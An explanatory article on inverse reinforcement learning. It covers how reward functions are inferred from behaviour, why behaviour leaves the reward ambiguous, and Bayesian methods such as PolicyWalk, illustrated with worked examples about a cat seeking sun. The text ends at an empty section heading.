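# Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring reward functions from behaviour with Bayesian and neural methods

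## The problem of inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation or action, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects a high total over time. IRL starts with the behaviour and infers the reward function. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists applications including predicting taxi routes, modelling pedestrians, and teaching a remotely controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres from a human operator's preferences over 24 features of flight. IRL is informally called "reverse reinforcement learning", but *Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Veeriah and Whiteson, 2020)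 uses that phrase for estimating past quantities, such as how much charge a drone has used since it last left its charging station.

Reward functions are hard to write by hand, which is the practical motive for inferring them from behaviour. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car joining a busy motorway. A designer might give +1 for any action near the junction that reduces the difference between two cars' speeds and −1 for any action that increases it. This leaves out the gaps in front and behind, so the designer adds terms and adjusts their weights, often by trial and error. Human drivers merge every day without being able to state the formula, and Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that vehicle manufacturers can cheaply collect recordings of their driving.

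### The forward problem

Nearly all work on IRL models the agent's environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the present state and action), a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected total discounted reward for an agent that starts in that state and follows the policy.

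The quantity that matters most in IRL is the optimal Q-value, Q*(s,a): the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′,a′) ],

where s′ is the next state and E averages over the states that might come next. Q* appears on both sides, but this causes no trouble, since for γ below 1 exactly one function satisfies the equation.

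Suppose a cat is in a room with one patch of sun. There are two states, sun and shade, and in each the cat can stay or cross to the other. Each time step that begins in the sun gives a reward of 1, each step that begins in the shade gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A cat that always stays in the sun collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so Q*(sun, stay) = 10. Crossing from the shade gives no reward now but reaches the sun one step later, so Q*(shade, cross) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The other two values are Q*(shade, stay) = 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and Q*(sun, cross) = 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. In both states, the better action's value is 0.9 higher.

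In a realistic problem, getting from R to Q* means solving a planning problem, which can take a great deal of computation. The return journey is short. Rearranged, the Bellman equation reads

R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ · E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′,a′) ],

and for the cat in the sun this gives 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1, the reward we started with. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build their whole method on this asymmetry: they infer Q-values first and read the rewards off afterwards.

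### The inverse problem

The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998. As Ramachandran and Amir (2007) report in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, he asked for the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment. In MDP terms, the learner knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, but not the reward function. It also has the policy of a demonstrator (most papers say "expert") or, more realistically, a set of trajectories, which are sequences of the demonstrator's states and actions. Some later methods do not assume that the learner knows the transition probabilities.

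Arora and Doshi define the task as finding the reward that "best explains" the observed behaviour. Most of the difficulty is in defining "best explains", because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and so, in one sense, explains any behaviour.

Control engineers had met the same problem a generation earlier. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) sought all the performance indices under which a given control law would be optimal. Kalman gave a complete analysis for linear systems with quadratic costs and a single control variable. In much of the later machine-learning work, researchers settled for finding a single reward function. According to Bajgar and colleagues, the two research communities have stayed somewhat separate and use different methods.

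Ramachandran and Amir distinguish two reasons for inferring a reward function. In reward learning, the reward itself is of interest, as when a biologist models an animal's choices or a poker program models an opponent's preference for certain hands. In apprenticeship learning, the goal is a policy that performs well under the demonstrator's true reward, and the inferred reward is a means of finding that policy.

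The standard of success depends on why the reward is being inferred. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) prove that their algorithm yields a policy that performs close to the demonstrator's, even though it may never recover the demonstrator's reward. That is enough for learning to perform the task, but not for learning what the demonstrator cares about. Skalse and Abate (2024) mainly address the second goal in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

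### Why not simply copy the behaviour?

Behavioural cloning is a more direct method if the aim is only to act like the demonstrator. It trains a model to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, as one would train any classifier, without inferring a reward function. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, recommends cloning for predicting a traveller's next move when conditions stay close to those in the data. The central weakness of cloning is that one wrong prediction can put the model in a state that the training data never covered, where the next prediction is likely to be worse.

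Changes in the environment do more damage. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a cloned driver that learns to turn right at a particular intersection. If the road on the right is closed, what the driver learned there is useless. A learner that had inferred the demonstrator's dislike of slow roads and stop signs could plan a new route with the same reward. Arora and Doshi note that even a change in how noisily the environment responds to actions can make a learned policy unusable while leaving the reward intact. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) mention the common case of demonstrations collected in a simulator for a robot that must then work in the real world, with different dynamics and perhaps extra constraints.

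A reward transfers to a new setting only if the learner has expressed it in terms that keep their meaning there, and only if the demonstrations were enough to pick out those terms. If the patch of sun moves from the left of the room to the right, a reward for "being in the sun" still produces sensible plans, but a reward for "being on the left", which fitted the original behaviour equally well, now sends the cat into the shade. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that a reward can "in principle" transfer, a qualification that is needed because demonstrations from a single environment only partly determine the reward.

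### From reward to behaviour

To infer rewards from behaviour, a learner needs an assumption, called the behavioural model, about how rewards produce behaviour. According to Skalse and Abate, most IRL algorithms use one of three such models.

The **optimal** model assumes that the demonstrator always takes an action with the highest Q*. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), the first paper to give algorithms for the problem, made this assumption. It is simple but brittle. If the cat wanders out of the sun even once, the model rules out the reward for sun, however many hours the cat has spent lying in it. Human demonstrations often contain such slips, so a set of them may be optimal only under trivial reward functions, such as one that is zero everywhere.

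**Boltzmann-rational.** The demonstrator usually takes good actions and sometimes takes bad ones, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones:

P(a | s) = exp(β·Q*(s,a)) / Σ exp(β·Q*(s,a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s. The number β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. In the shade, crossing beats staying by 0.9. With β = 0 the cat chooses at random; with β = 1 it crosses with probability 0.71, and with β = 5 with probability 0.99. As β grows without limit the model approaches the optimal one. Only the product of β and Q* enters the formula, so a careful demonstrator with small rewards behaves exactly like a careless one with large rewards, and the learner has to fix one of the two by assumption.

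The notation for this parameter differs confusingly between papers. Ramachandran and Amir write it as α, while Lazzati and Metelli use β for its reciprocal. Skalse and Abate call β a temperature, even though a higher β means less randomness here and a higher temperature normally means more.

In the **maximum causal entropy** model, the demonstrator maximises expected reward plus a bonus at each step of α times the policy's entropy in that state. Entropy is zero when one action is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely. The resulting policy has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann policy, with 1/α in place of β and a "soft" Q-value in place of Q*. The soft Q-value comes from replacing the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smooth version, α·log Σ exp(Q(s′,a′)/α).

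The last two models differ in how they treat the demonstrator's future mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator scores each action as if it would act perfectly from the next step on, even though it will still make mistakes. Under maximum causal entropy, the scores account for the randomness of later actions. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several changes. A traveller who might miss a connection may well prefer the direct train, even though a perfect traveller would not, and the entropy term roughly captures this. In the cat's room the two models give identical probabilities, because each state is one step away from the other and no choice leaves the cat more exposed to later mistakes.

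None of the three is a serious theory of human psychology, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge. They find that some mild errors in the assumptions can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

### Bayes' rule

The Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models give a probability for any observed action under any proposed reward. With that in hand, the learner can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of data:

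P(R | D) = P(D | R) · P(R) / P(D).

D stands for the demonstrations. P(R) is the prior, the learner's belief about the reward before seeing them. P(D | R) is the likelihood, the probability of the demonstrations if R were the true reward, which comes from the behavioural model. The posterior P(R | D) is the learner's belief after seeing the demonstrations. P(D) makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a trajectory also depends on how the environment responded to each action, but those factors are the same for every candidate reward, so they cancel.

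Suppose an observer considers only two possibilities: the cat likes sun (1 in the sun, 0 in the shade) or it likes shade (the reverse), each with prior probability one half. The cat crosses from shade to sun. With β = 1, the likelihood of this is 0.71 under the first reward and 0.29 under the second, so the posterior probability that the cat likes sun is 0.71. If the cat then stays put for four steps, each step multiplies the odds by about 2.46, bringing them to about 90 to 1 after all five observations. A single action is stronger evidence if the observer assumes the demonstrator is more reliable. With β = 5, the first crossing alone would have produced the same odds.

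The arithmetic is easy with two candidate rewards, but real problems have infinitely many. To compute the likelihood of any one of them, the learner must first compute Q* for that reward.

### Two separate choices

A learner also needs a way to represent a reward function. The simplest is a table with one number for each state, or for each state and action. A table can express any reward on a finite set of states, but it grows with the number of states and does not by itself generalise from one state to similar ones.

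A weighted sum of features, R(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + … + w_kφ_k(s,a), is more compact. Each φ measures something a person has chosen in advance, such as speed or distance to the next car, and the learner infers only the weights w. The helicopter reward used 24 features. The learner cannot discover a preference for something the features do not measure. A neural network takes a description of the state, possibly raw pixels, and computes the reward through many layers of adjustable parameters. Nobody has to choose the features by hand, but the reward is much harder to interpret.

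The learner may return either a single reward function (a point estimate) or a probability distribution over many. This choice is separate from how the reward is represented, and both a weighted sum and a neural network can be used with either kind of answer. Arora and Doshi combine the two choices when they list a weighted sum, a probability distribution and a neural network as three common forms for the unknown reward.

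| Representation of the reward | Single answer | Distribution or other measure of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Ng and Russell | Ramachandran and Amir |
| Weighted features | Abbeel and Ng | Villin and colleagues (confidence region) |
| Neural network | Maximum Entropy Deep IRL, as described by Gleave and Toyer | Bajgar and colleagues |

Two of the entries fit a little loosely. Villin and colleagues compute one estimate of the weights and an ellipsoid around it that, given enough data, contains the true weights with high probability. This ellipsoid expresses uncertainty but is not a posterior. In Bajgar and colleagues' method, the network outputs a mean and a spread for each Q-value, and the distribution over rewards follows from the rearranged Bellman equation.

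In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim (2011) define a prior and a likelihood but return only the reward that maximises the posterior, so a method with "Bayesian" in its title does not necessarily return a full posterior. They also show that most earlier IRL algorithms fit the same scheme, including several that were not originally presented as Bayesian.

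## Why behaviour does not settle the reward

Many rewards fit the same behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell determined exactly which rewards fit in the simplest case: a finite set of states, a reward that depends only on the state, and a demonstrator whose whole policy is known and optimal.

### The condition for optimality

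Label the actions so that the demonstrator's choice in every state has the name a1. This loses no generality, because a1 can stand for a different movement in each state. Let R be the vector of rewards, one per state, and V the vector of values under the demonstrator's policy. Let P_a be the matrix whose row for state s gives the probability of each next state after action a. A demonstrator that always takes a1 collects the reward of the present state and then the discounted value of the next one, so V = R + γP_a1 V. Rearranged, this is

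V = (I − γP_a1)^(-1) R,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists whenever γ is below 1.

For a1 to be optimal, no departure from it may pay. The agent gets the reward of its present state whatever it does, so two actions differ only in where they lead. In lecture slides titled *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh uses this to reduce the Bellman equation to the requirement that P_a1 V ≥ P_a V, in every state and for every other action a. Putting in the expression for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

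(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 0.

Each state and alternative action gives one inequality, which is linear in R. Any constant reward, including R = 0, satisfies all of them. If every state gives the same reward c, every state has the value c/(1 − γ). Since each row of a transition matrix sums to 1, P_a1 V and P_a V are equal, and the left-hand side of each inequality is zero.

In the cat example, a1 means staying when in the sun and crossing when in the shade. The condition then becomes R(sun) ≥ R(shade). Rewards of 1 and 0 for sun and shade satisfy this, but so do 1000 and 999, or −3 and −50. The cat's behaviour therefore shows which place it prefers, but not by how much.

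### Choosing one reward by linear programming

Ng and Russell's remedy was to add criteria for what makes a reward a good explanation. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) describes them. The inequalities stay as constraints, and among the rewards that pass, the learner looks for the one that maximises

Σ_s min over a≠a1 of [(P_a1(s) − P_a(s))(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R] − λ Σ_s |R(s)|,

where P_a(s) is the row of P_a for state s. The first sum adds up, over all states, the margin by which a1 beats the next-best action. A constant reward has a margin of zero everywhere, so it scores badly. Multiplying a reward by ten also multiplies its margins by ten, so the method needs a cap on the size of each R(s). The last term is an L1 penalty, which charges for the total size of the rewards and tends to push most of them to exactly zero. A larger λ gives a simpler reward, with only a few states that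 matter.

This can be written as a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly even with many variables. One extra variable per state replaces the minimum in the formula. The variable may not exceed any of that state's margins, so the maximisation raises it to the smallest of them. The absolute values can be removed in a similar way.

In the cat's room, both margins equal R(sun) − R(shade). With a cap of 1, the programme returns 1 for sun and −1 for shade when λ is below 2, and zero for both when λ is above 2. The original reward of 1 and 0 is never the unique answer. For λ below 2, the result leads to the right behaviour, but its exact numbers come from the cap and from maximising the margins. Ng and Russell called their criteria heuristics, and Choi and Kim later recast the method as a special case of Bayesian estimation.

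### Copying performance without finding the reward

Four years later, Abbeel and Ng found a way to do without the right answer. With the reward written as a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w·φ(s), they defined the feature expectations of a policy π as

μ(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t) ],

the expected discounted total of each feature. If the cat's two features are "in the sun" and "in the shade", a cat that always stays in the sun has feature expectations of (10, 0).

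Because the reward is linear in the features, the value of a policy is w·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value under every w, including the unknown true one. An approximate match is also enough. If the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1 and μ(π) is within distance ε of the demonstrator's μ_E, the policy's value differs from the demonstrator's by at most ε.

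The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and repeats a short loop:

1. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
2. If the margin is ε or less, stop.
3. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 1.

When the loop stops, some mixture of the collected policies has feature expectations within ε of the demonstrator's. The agent follows the mixture by drawing one policy at random at the start of each run and using it throughout. Abbeel and Ng prove that with k features the loop stops after at most on the order of k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1 − γ)ε)) rounds. Neither this bound nor their bound on the number of demonstrations depends on the number of states. The demonstrator need not be optimal, since the proof uses only its feature expectations. If the features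 can only approximate the true reward, the resulting loss in performance is at most proportional to the largest approximation error.

Abbeel and Ng first tested this on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, where 30% of moves sent the agent in a random direction. They divided the grid into 64 square regions, about a tenth of which carried a reward, and used one feature per region. Their algorithm approached the demonstrator's performance after only a few trajectories. A learner that copied the demonstrator's action in familiar states and moved at random elsewhere needed far more. Two other learners, which learned one rule for acting in each region, never performed as well, because no policy of that form can.

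In the second experiment, one of the authors drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, on a motorway where all the other cars were slower. The "nice" style put avoiding collisions first and preferred the right-hand lane, while the "nasty" style was to hit as many cars as possible. The authors picked one of the learned policies by inspection and judged that the algorithm had reproduced all five styles. The nice driver and the learned policy both spent 60% of the time in the right lane. The match was looser for the nasty style, where the driver spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learned policy spent 32%.

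The learned weights mostly look sensible. Collisions, for example, get −0.08 in the nice style and +0.23 in the nasty one. But in one style, the driver kept to the verge on the right and came back onto the road only to hit cars. The right lane still got a slightly higher weight (0.059) than the verge (0.056), although the driver spent 71% of the time on the verge. The weights on nearby cars may explain this, but the theory does not guarantee that any of the weights are right. Because the performance guarantee holds for every w, the algorithm can match the driver's performance without identifying the true w.

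### Potential shaping

Scaling a reward or adding a constant to it creates only a mild ambiguity, since it remains obvious which states the agent likes. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described a more drastic one. If Φ, called a potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state, and γ is the discount factor, then adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

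Suppose a cat can be on the floor, a chair or a windowsill. From the floor it can stay or jump to the chair, from the chair it can jump to the sill or the floor, and from the sill it can stay or jump to the floor. Each step that begins on the sill gives a reward of 1, all other steps give 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. We then shape this reward with a potential of 10 for the chair and 0 elsewhere.

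| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original Q* | Shaped Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor, stay | 0 | 0 | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| Floor to chair | 0 | 9 | 8.10 | 8.10 |
| Chair to floor | 0 | −10 | 7.29 | −2.71 |
| Chair to sill | 0 | −10 | 9.00 | −1.00 |
| Sill, stay | 1 | 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Sill to floor | 1 | 1 | 8.29 | 8.29 |

The cat's best action in every state is the same as before, even though the shaped reward makes it look as if the cat loves jumping onto chairs and hates getting off them. On the chair, both Q-values have dropped by 10, so the gap between them is still 1.71. Klassen (2016) goes through the general proof in slides on the 1999 paper. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation turns it into the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, so the new Q-value is always Q*(s,a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, the gaps between Q-values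 don't change. Boltzmann probabilities depend only on those gaps, so the cat would also make each mistake with the same probability as before.

Other kinds of bonus do change behaviour. In Klassen's example, a bicycle has to reach a goal and earns 3 extra points for each move in the right direction, so its best plan is to ride in circles and never arrive. This had happened to Randløv and Alstrøm in 1998, when their simulated bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A potential does not reward such loops. The cat that jumps onto the chair and straight off again gains 9 and then loses 10 one step later, and that loss is worth exactly 9 after discounting.

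Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any change to the reward other than potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number can change which policy is optimal in some environment. But a learner usually watches a demonstrator in one environment, where many more changes leave the optimal policy the same.

### What each behavioural model leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, identified exactly which changes to the reward remain undetectable even with unlimited data. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as the current state and action, which allows a further kind of ambiguity. Suppose the jump from chair to sill succeeds half the time. A reward of 1 for landing and 0 for slipping has the same average as 0 for landing and 1 for slipping, so both lead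 to the same behaviour. Skalse and colleagues call a change that preserves the average reward for each state and action S′-redistribution.

| Behavioural model | Undetectable changes to the reward | What all compatible rewards share in that environment |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Any change that keeps the same best actions in every state | The set of optimal policies |
| Boltzmann-rational | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
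| Maximum causal entropy | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | The ranking of all policies |

An optimal demonstrator is thus the least informative of the three. Its behaviour shows which actions are best, but not how much worse the others are. The frequency of a noisy demonstrator's mistakes shows how large those differences are. The entry for the optimal model also assumes that the demonstrator takes every action that ties for best. If the cat always picks the same one of two equally good routes, the learner cannot tell that the other was just as good.

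The last column comes from Skalse and Abate, who consider the ambiguity of the two noisy models harmless in the original environment. Every compatible reward ranks all policies correctly there, provided that the demonstrator behaves as the model assumes. Trajectories leave some ambiguity that a full policy would not. Skalse and colleagues show that in states an optimal demonstrator never enters, the reward can take any value low enough that going there would not have been worthwhile.

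The problem is much worse when the environment changes. Suppose the cat gets a reward of 1 for attempting the jump to the sill, whether it lands or slips. If it has a 50% chance of landing, a reward of 1001 for landing and −999 for slipping also averages 1, so the learner cannot rule it out. If a new rug raises that chance to 60%, the average of the false reward rises to 201 while the true one stays at 1. Skalse and Abate prove that all three models have this problem for any change in the transition probabilities, however small. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies alike, to 1. After any such change, some of the rewards that fitted the original behaviour are a distance of 1 apart.

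They prove the same for a change of discount factor, as long as actions have some effect on what happens next. In the example of the cat and the chair, if γ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the cat still goes to the windowsill under the original reward, but under the shaped reward it hops between floor and chair for ever. It gains 9 by jumping up, and the 10 it loses by leaving the chair a step later is discounted to 5.

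These are worst cases, and a sensible algorithm would be unlikely to choose 1001 and −999 over 1 and 1. But both pairs fit the data equally well, so the algorithm would be relying on a built-in preference for small or simple rewards.

### Watching the demonstrator in more than one setting

If a reward learned in one environment can fail in another, then behaviour in the other should carry new information. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, made this precise for a maximum causal entropy demonstrator whose reward depends only on state and action. They begin with a single environment. For any function v that gives a number to each state, there is exactly one reward that produces the observed policy π and has v as its value function:

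R(s,a) = α·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)],

where the learner has to know the entropy weight α. The policy places no restriction on v. The windowsill cat has two actions in each of three states, and so six unknown rewards. Its policy supplies three independent probabilities, one per state, and this leaves three numbers free. Cao and colleagues trace the trouble to the Q-value, in which the immediate reward and the value of what comes later are already added together.

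If a second demonstrator has the same reward but a different discount factor or different transition probabilities, the formula applies to each demonstrator with its own v, and both versions must give the same R. Setting them equal yields one linear equation for each pair of state and action. The unknowns are the two values of v at each state. If the discount factors or transition probabilities differ enough, the equations fix the reward up to an added constant, which behaviour can't determine because the constant never affects it.

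Two environments can still differ too little to identify the reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this in terms of shaping. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same false one, the behaviour in both environments fits the false reward too. Environments that barely differ enough are also a problem in practice, because a learner must estimate the policies from limited data. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations must be well conditioned, so that small errors in the policies do not become large errors in the reward. Their theorem also does not cover rewards that depend on the next state. For the windowsill cat, such a reward could have up to 18 separate numbers, and two policies supply only six.

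A deadline can also help identify the reward within a single environment. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies demonstrators who act for a fixed number of steps in an environment without chance. With one starting state, maximum entropy behaviour always reveals how the total rewards of whole trajectories compare. Working out the reward of each action from those totals requires a sufficiently varied set of trajectories. For example, if the agent has to alternate between two groups of states, a bonus in one group can cancel a penalty in the other on every trajectory. Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to environments with chance. Their proof suggests that a deadline helps because choices on the last step reflect only immediate rewards, so the learner can work backwards from there.

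### Keeping the whole set

Some recent work tries to describe every reward the demonstrator may be optimising instead of choosing one. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines the "feasible set" as all such rewards and extends the definition to demonstrators who fall short of the optimum by a known amount. But it argues that the feasible set is hard to use in practice and needs a replacement.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, build the set of possible rewards from several imperfect demonstrators. Each demonstrator has a bound ε on how far its performance may fall below the best possible. The bound gives linear constraints on the reward, similar to Ng and Russell's inequalities with some slack, and the learner keeps only the rewards that satisfy every demonstrator's constraints. Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the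 set, and is certain to shrink it if the new demonstrator spends enough time, relative to its own ε, on actions that no earlier demonstrator took.

They also prove that if the demonstrators' shortcomings vary enough, the set can approach the one that an optimal demonstrator would have left, even if none of the actual demonstrators is close to optimal. In some of the same cases, the maximum entropy and ranking methods that they compare keep a fixed error, partly because fitting by likelihood tends to give a high reward to whatever the demonstrators did often, including their shared bad habits. However, if the bounds overstate how good a demonstrator is, the constraints can exclude the true reward.

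Every policy is optimal under a constant reward, so no demonstration, good or bad, can remove that reward from the feasible set, and a solver that looks for any feasible reward may well return it. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues therefore add criteria for choosing within the set. One of these is related to the reward centroids of Lazzati and Metelli, which represent the set by a central member.

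## The Bayesian view: infer a distribution over rewards

A feasible set separates rewards that fit the behaviour from those that don't. Bayesian methods also estimate how plausible each reward is. Ramachandran and Amir, who introduced the approach in 2007, argued that a typical IRL problem contains too little information for a single answer, so the learner needs a probability distribution to represent its uncertainty.

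Their example has four states, s0 to s3. The demonstrator's usual action in s1 leads back to s1 with probability 0.4, and to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each. Every other action is deterministic, and the demonstrator's policy keeps returning to s1. Perhaps s1 has a high reward. Or the reward may be at s2, and the demonstrator returns to s1 for another 30% chance of reaching it. The same could be true of s3. A method that returns a single reward function has to pick one of these explanations, and its user may never learn about the other two.

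Bajgar and colleagues make a similar case against the large-scale IRL systems now used in Google Maps and self-driving vehicles, which generally learn a single reward. They add that a limited number of demonstrations leaves uncertainty beyond the ambiguity that no amount of data can remove. A posterior distribution over rewards represents both kinds of uncertainty.

### Ramachandran and Amir's model

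Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise its total reward, which rules out, for example, a demonstrator that sometimes acts at random to explore. They also assume that its policy is stationary, meaning that its choice of action depends only on the present state, not on the time or earlier events.

Given the reward, the observed actions are then independent of one another, so the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the single actions. Each of these has the Boltzmann form, with α in place of β. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, which gives the likelihood

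P(D | R) = exp(α · Σ Q*(s_i, a_i)) / Z,

where the sum runs over all the observed actions. Bayes' rule turns this into the posterior

P(R | D) = exp(α · Σ Q*(s_i, a_i)) · P(R) / Z′.

Unlike Ng and Russell's method, the Bayesian approach doesn't require a complete policy or a demonstrator that never makes mistakes. It can also combine evidence from several demonstrators.

The term Z makes the probabilities of all the actions available to the demonstrator add up to 1. Ramachandran and Amir call it a constant, but it depends on the reward, so leaving it out can favour the wrong reward. Suppose α is 1 and the cat from the first example crosses from shade to sun. Q*(shade, cross) is 9 if the cat gets 1 in the sun and 0 in the shade, but 10 if it gets 1 everywhere. Without Z, the constant reward therefore looks 2.7 times as plausible as the reward for sun, even though a cat with a constant reward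 would cross only half the time. With Z, the reward for sun correctly has the higher likelihood, 0.71 compared with 0.5 for the constant reward.

*Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023) proves that a learner can safely ignore this term if it is the same for every reward, and shows that it rarely is. In one example, a person shows a robot the angle at which to carry a cup. If the robot ignores the term and assumes the person is a very reliable teacher, it always concludes that the cup should be vertical, even when the person wants it horizontal. Later papers on Bayesian IRL, including the one by Bajgar and colleagues, usually divide by the sum over all actions in each state, as in the earlier Boltzmann formula.

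### What each prior assumes

Without other information, Ramachandran and Amir give every state's reward the same distribution, independently of the others. They offer several choices for that distribution.

The uniform prior makes every value between −Rmax and Rmax equally likely, and Ramachandran and Amir recommend it for a learner that knows nothing about the problem. Gaussian and Laplacian priors suit a world in which most states have rewards close to zero, but they differ in how they treat large values. Under a Laplacian prior, a reward of 2 in one state is as plausible as a reward of 1 in each of two states, while a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 1 makes the two smaller rewards 2.7 times as plausible. The Laplacian prior therefore penalises a few large rewards less. Ramachandran and Amir also prove that it connects their model to Ng and Russell's method.

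For planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones, "Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" suggests a Beta distribution, which puts most of its weight at the two ends of the reward range. But the formula it gives is symmetric, so high rewards are as likely as low ones. Modelling goals as rare would require an asymmetric Beta distribution with more weight at the low end.

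A prior can also link the rewards of different states. Ramachandran and Amir's example is an adventure game in which a player explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. A list of yes-or-no facts describes each state, such as whether the player has the key and whether the door is locked. States that differ in only one fact often have similar rewards, since it no longer matters whether the door is locked once the player has the treasure. To express this, they borrow the Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnets:

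P(R) ∝ exp(−J · Σ R(s)R(s′) − H · Σ R(s)).

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states and the second over all states. With this sign convention, a negative J makes neighbours likely to have similar rewards, and H shifts all the rewards up or down.

The choice of prior can matter a great deal when data are scarce. The earlier observer, who considered only two candidate rewards, reached odds of 90 to 1 in favour of sun after five observations. With a uniform prior, in which the rewards for sun and shade can each take any value from −1 to 1, the same observations give odds of only about 13 to 1 that the cat prefers sun. The uniform prior includes many cats that hardly care where they lie, and such cats often end up in the sun by chance.

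### The PolicyWalk sampler

Even with a uniform prior, the posterior is too complicated to work out exactly in most problems. Ramachandran and Amir therefore draw samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits plausible rewards more often than implausible ones. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, walks on a grid of reward functions whose neighbouring points differ by a small step δ:

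1. Pick a random reward R on the grid and compute its optimal policy π.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward R̃ at random.
3. Compute the Q-values of the old policy π under R̃. If some action now beats the one that π recommends, π is out of date, so compute the new optimal policy, starting from π.
4. Move to R̃ if its posterior probability is higher than that of R. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, and otherwise stay at R.
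5. Go back to step 2.

In the long run, the walk spends time at each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. Step 4 uses only a ratio, so the learner doesn't need to compute P(D), the total probability of the data, which would require summing over all possible rewards.

The likelihood depends on Q*, so each proposed reward requires solving a new planning problem. PolicyWalk saves work by storing the last optimal policy. As long as the policy stays the same, its Q-values are a linear function of the rewards and are easy to update. When the policy changes, the new one is usually similar, and a few rounds of improvement are enough to find it.

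In the cat example, with the same five observations, the uniform prior, α = 1 and δ = 0.5, suppose the walk has reached a reward of 0.5 for both sun and shade, and the stored policy is to go to the sun and stay there. If the algorithm proposes raising the reward for sun to 1, the stored policy is still optimal. The likelihood of the five observations rises from 0.031 to 0.085, so the walk moves. If the algorithm proposes lowering the reward for sun to 0, the stored policy fails the check in step 3 because the cat would do better in the shade, and the algorithm updates the policy. The likelihood falls to 0.009, so the walk moves with a probability of 0.29.

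Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) note in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the walk often rejects such random steps when they are large and produces nearly identical samples when they are small. PolicyWalk has nonetheless remained in use, including in one of the experiments in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

### How long the walk must be

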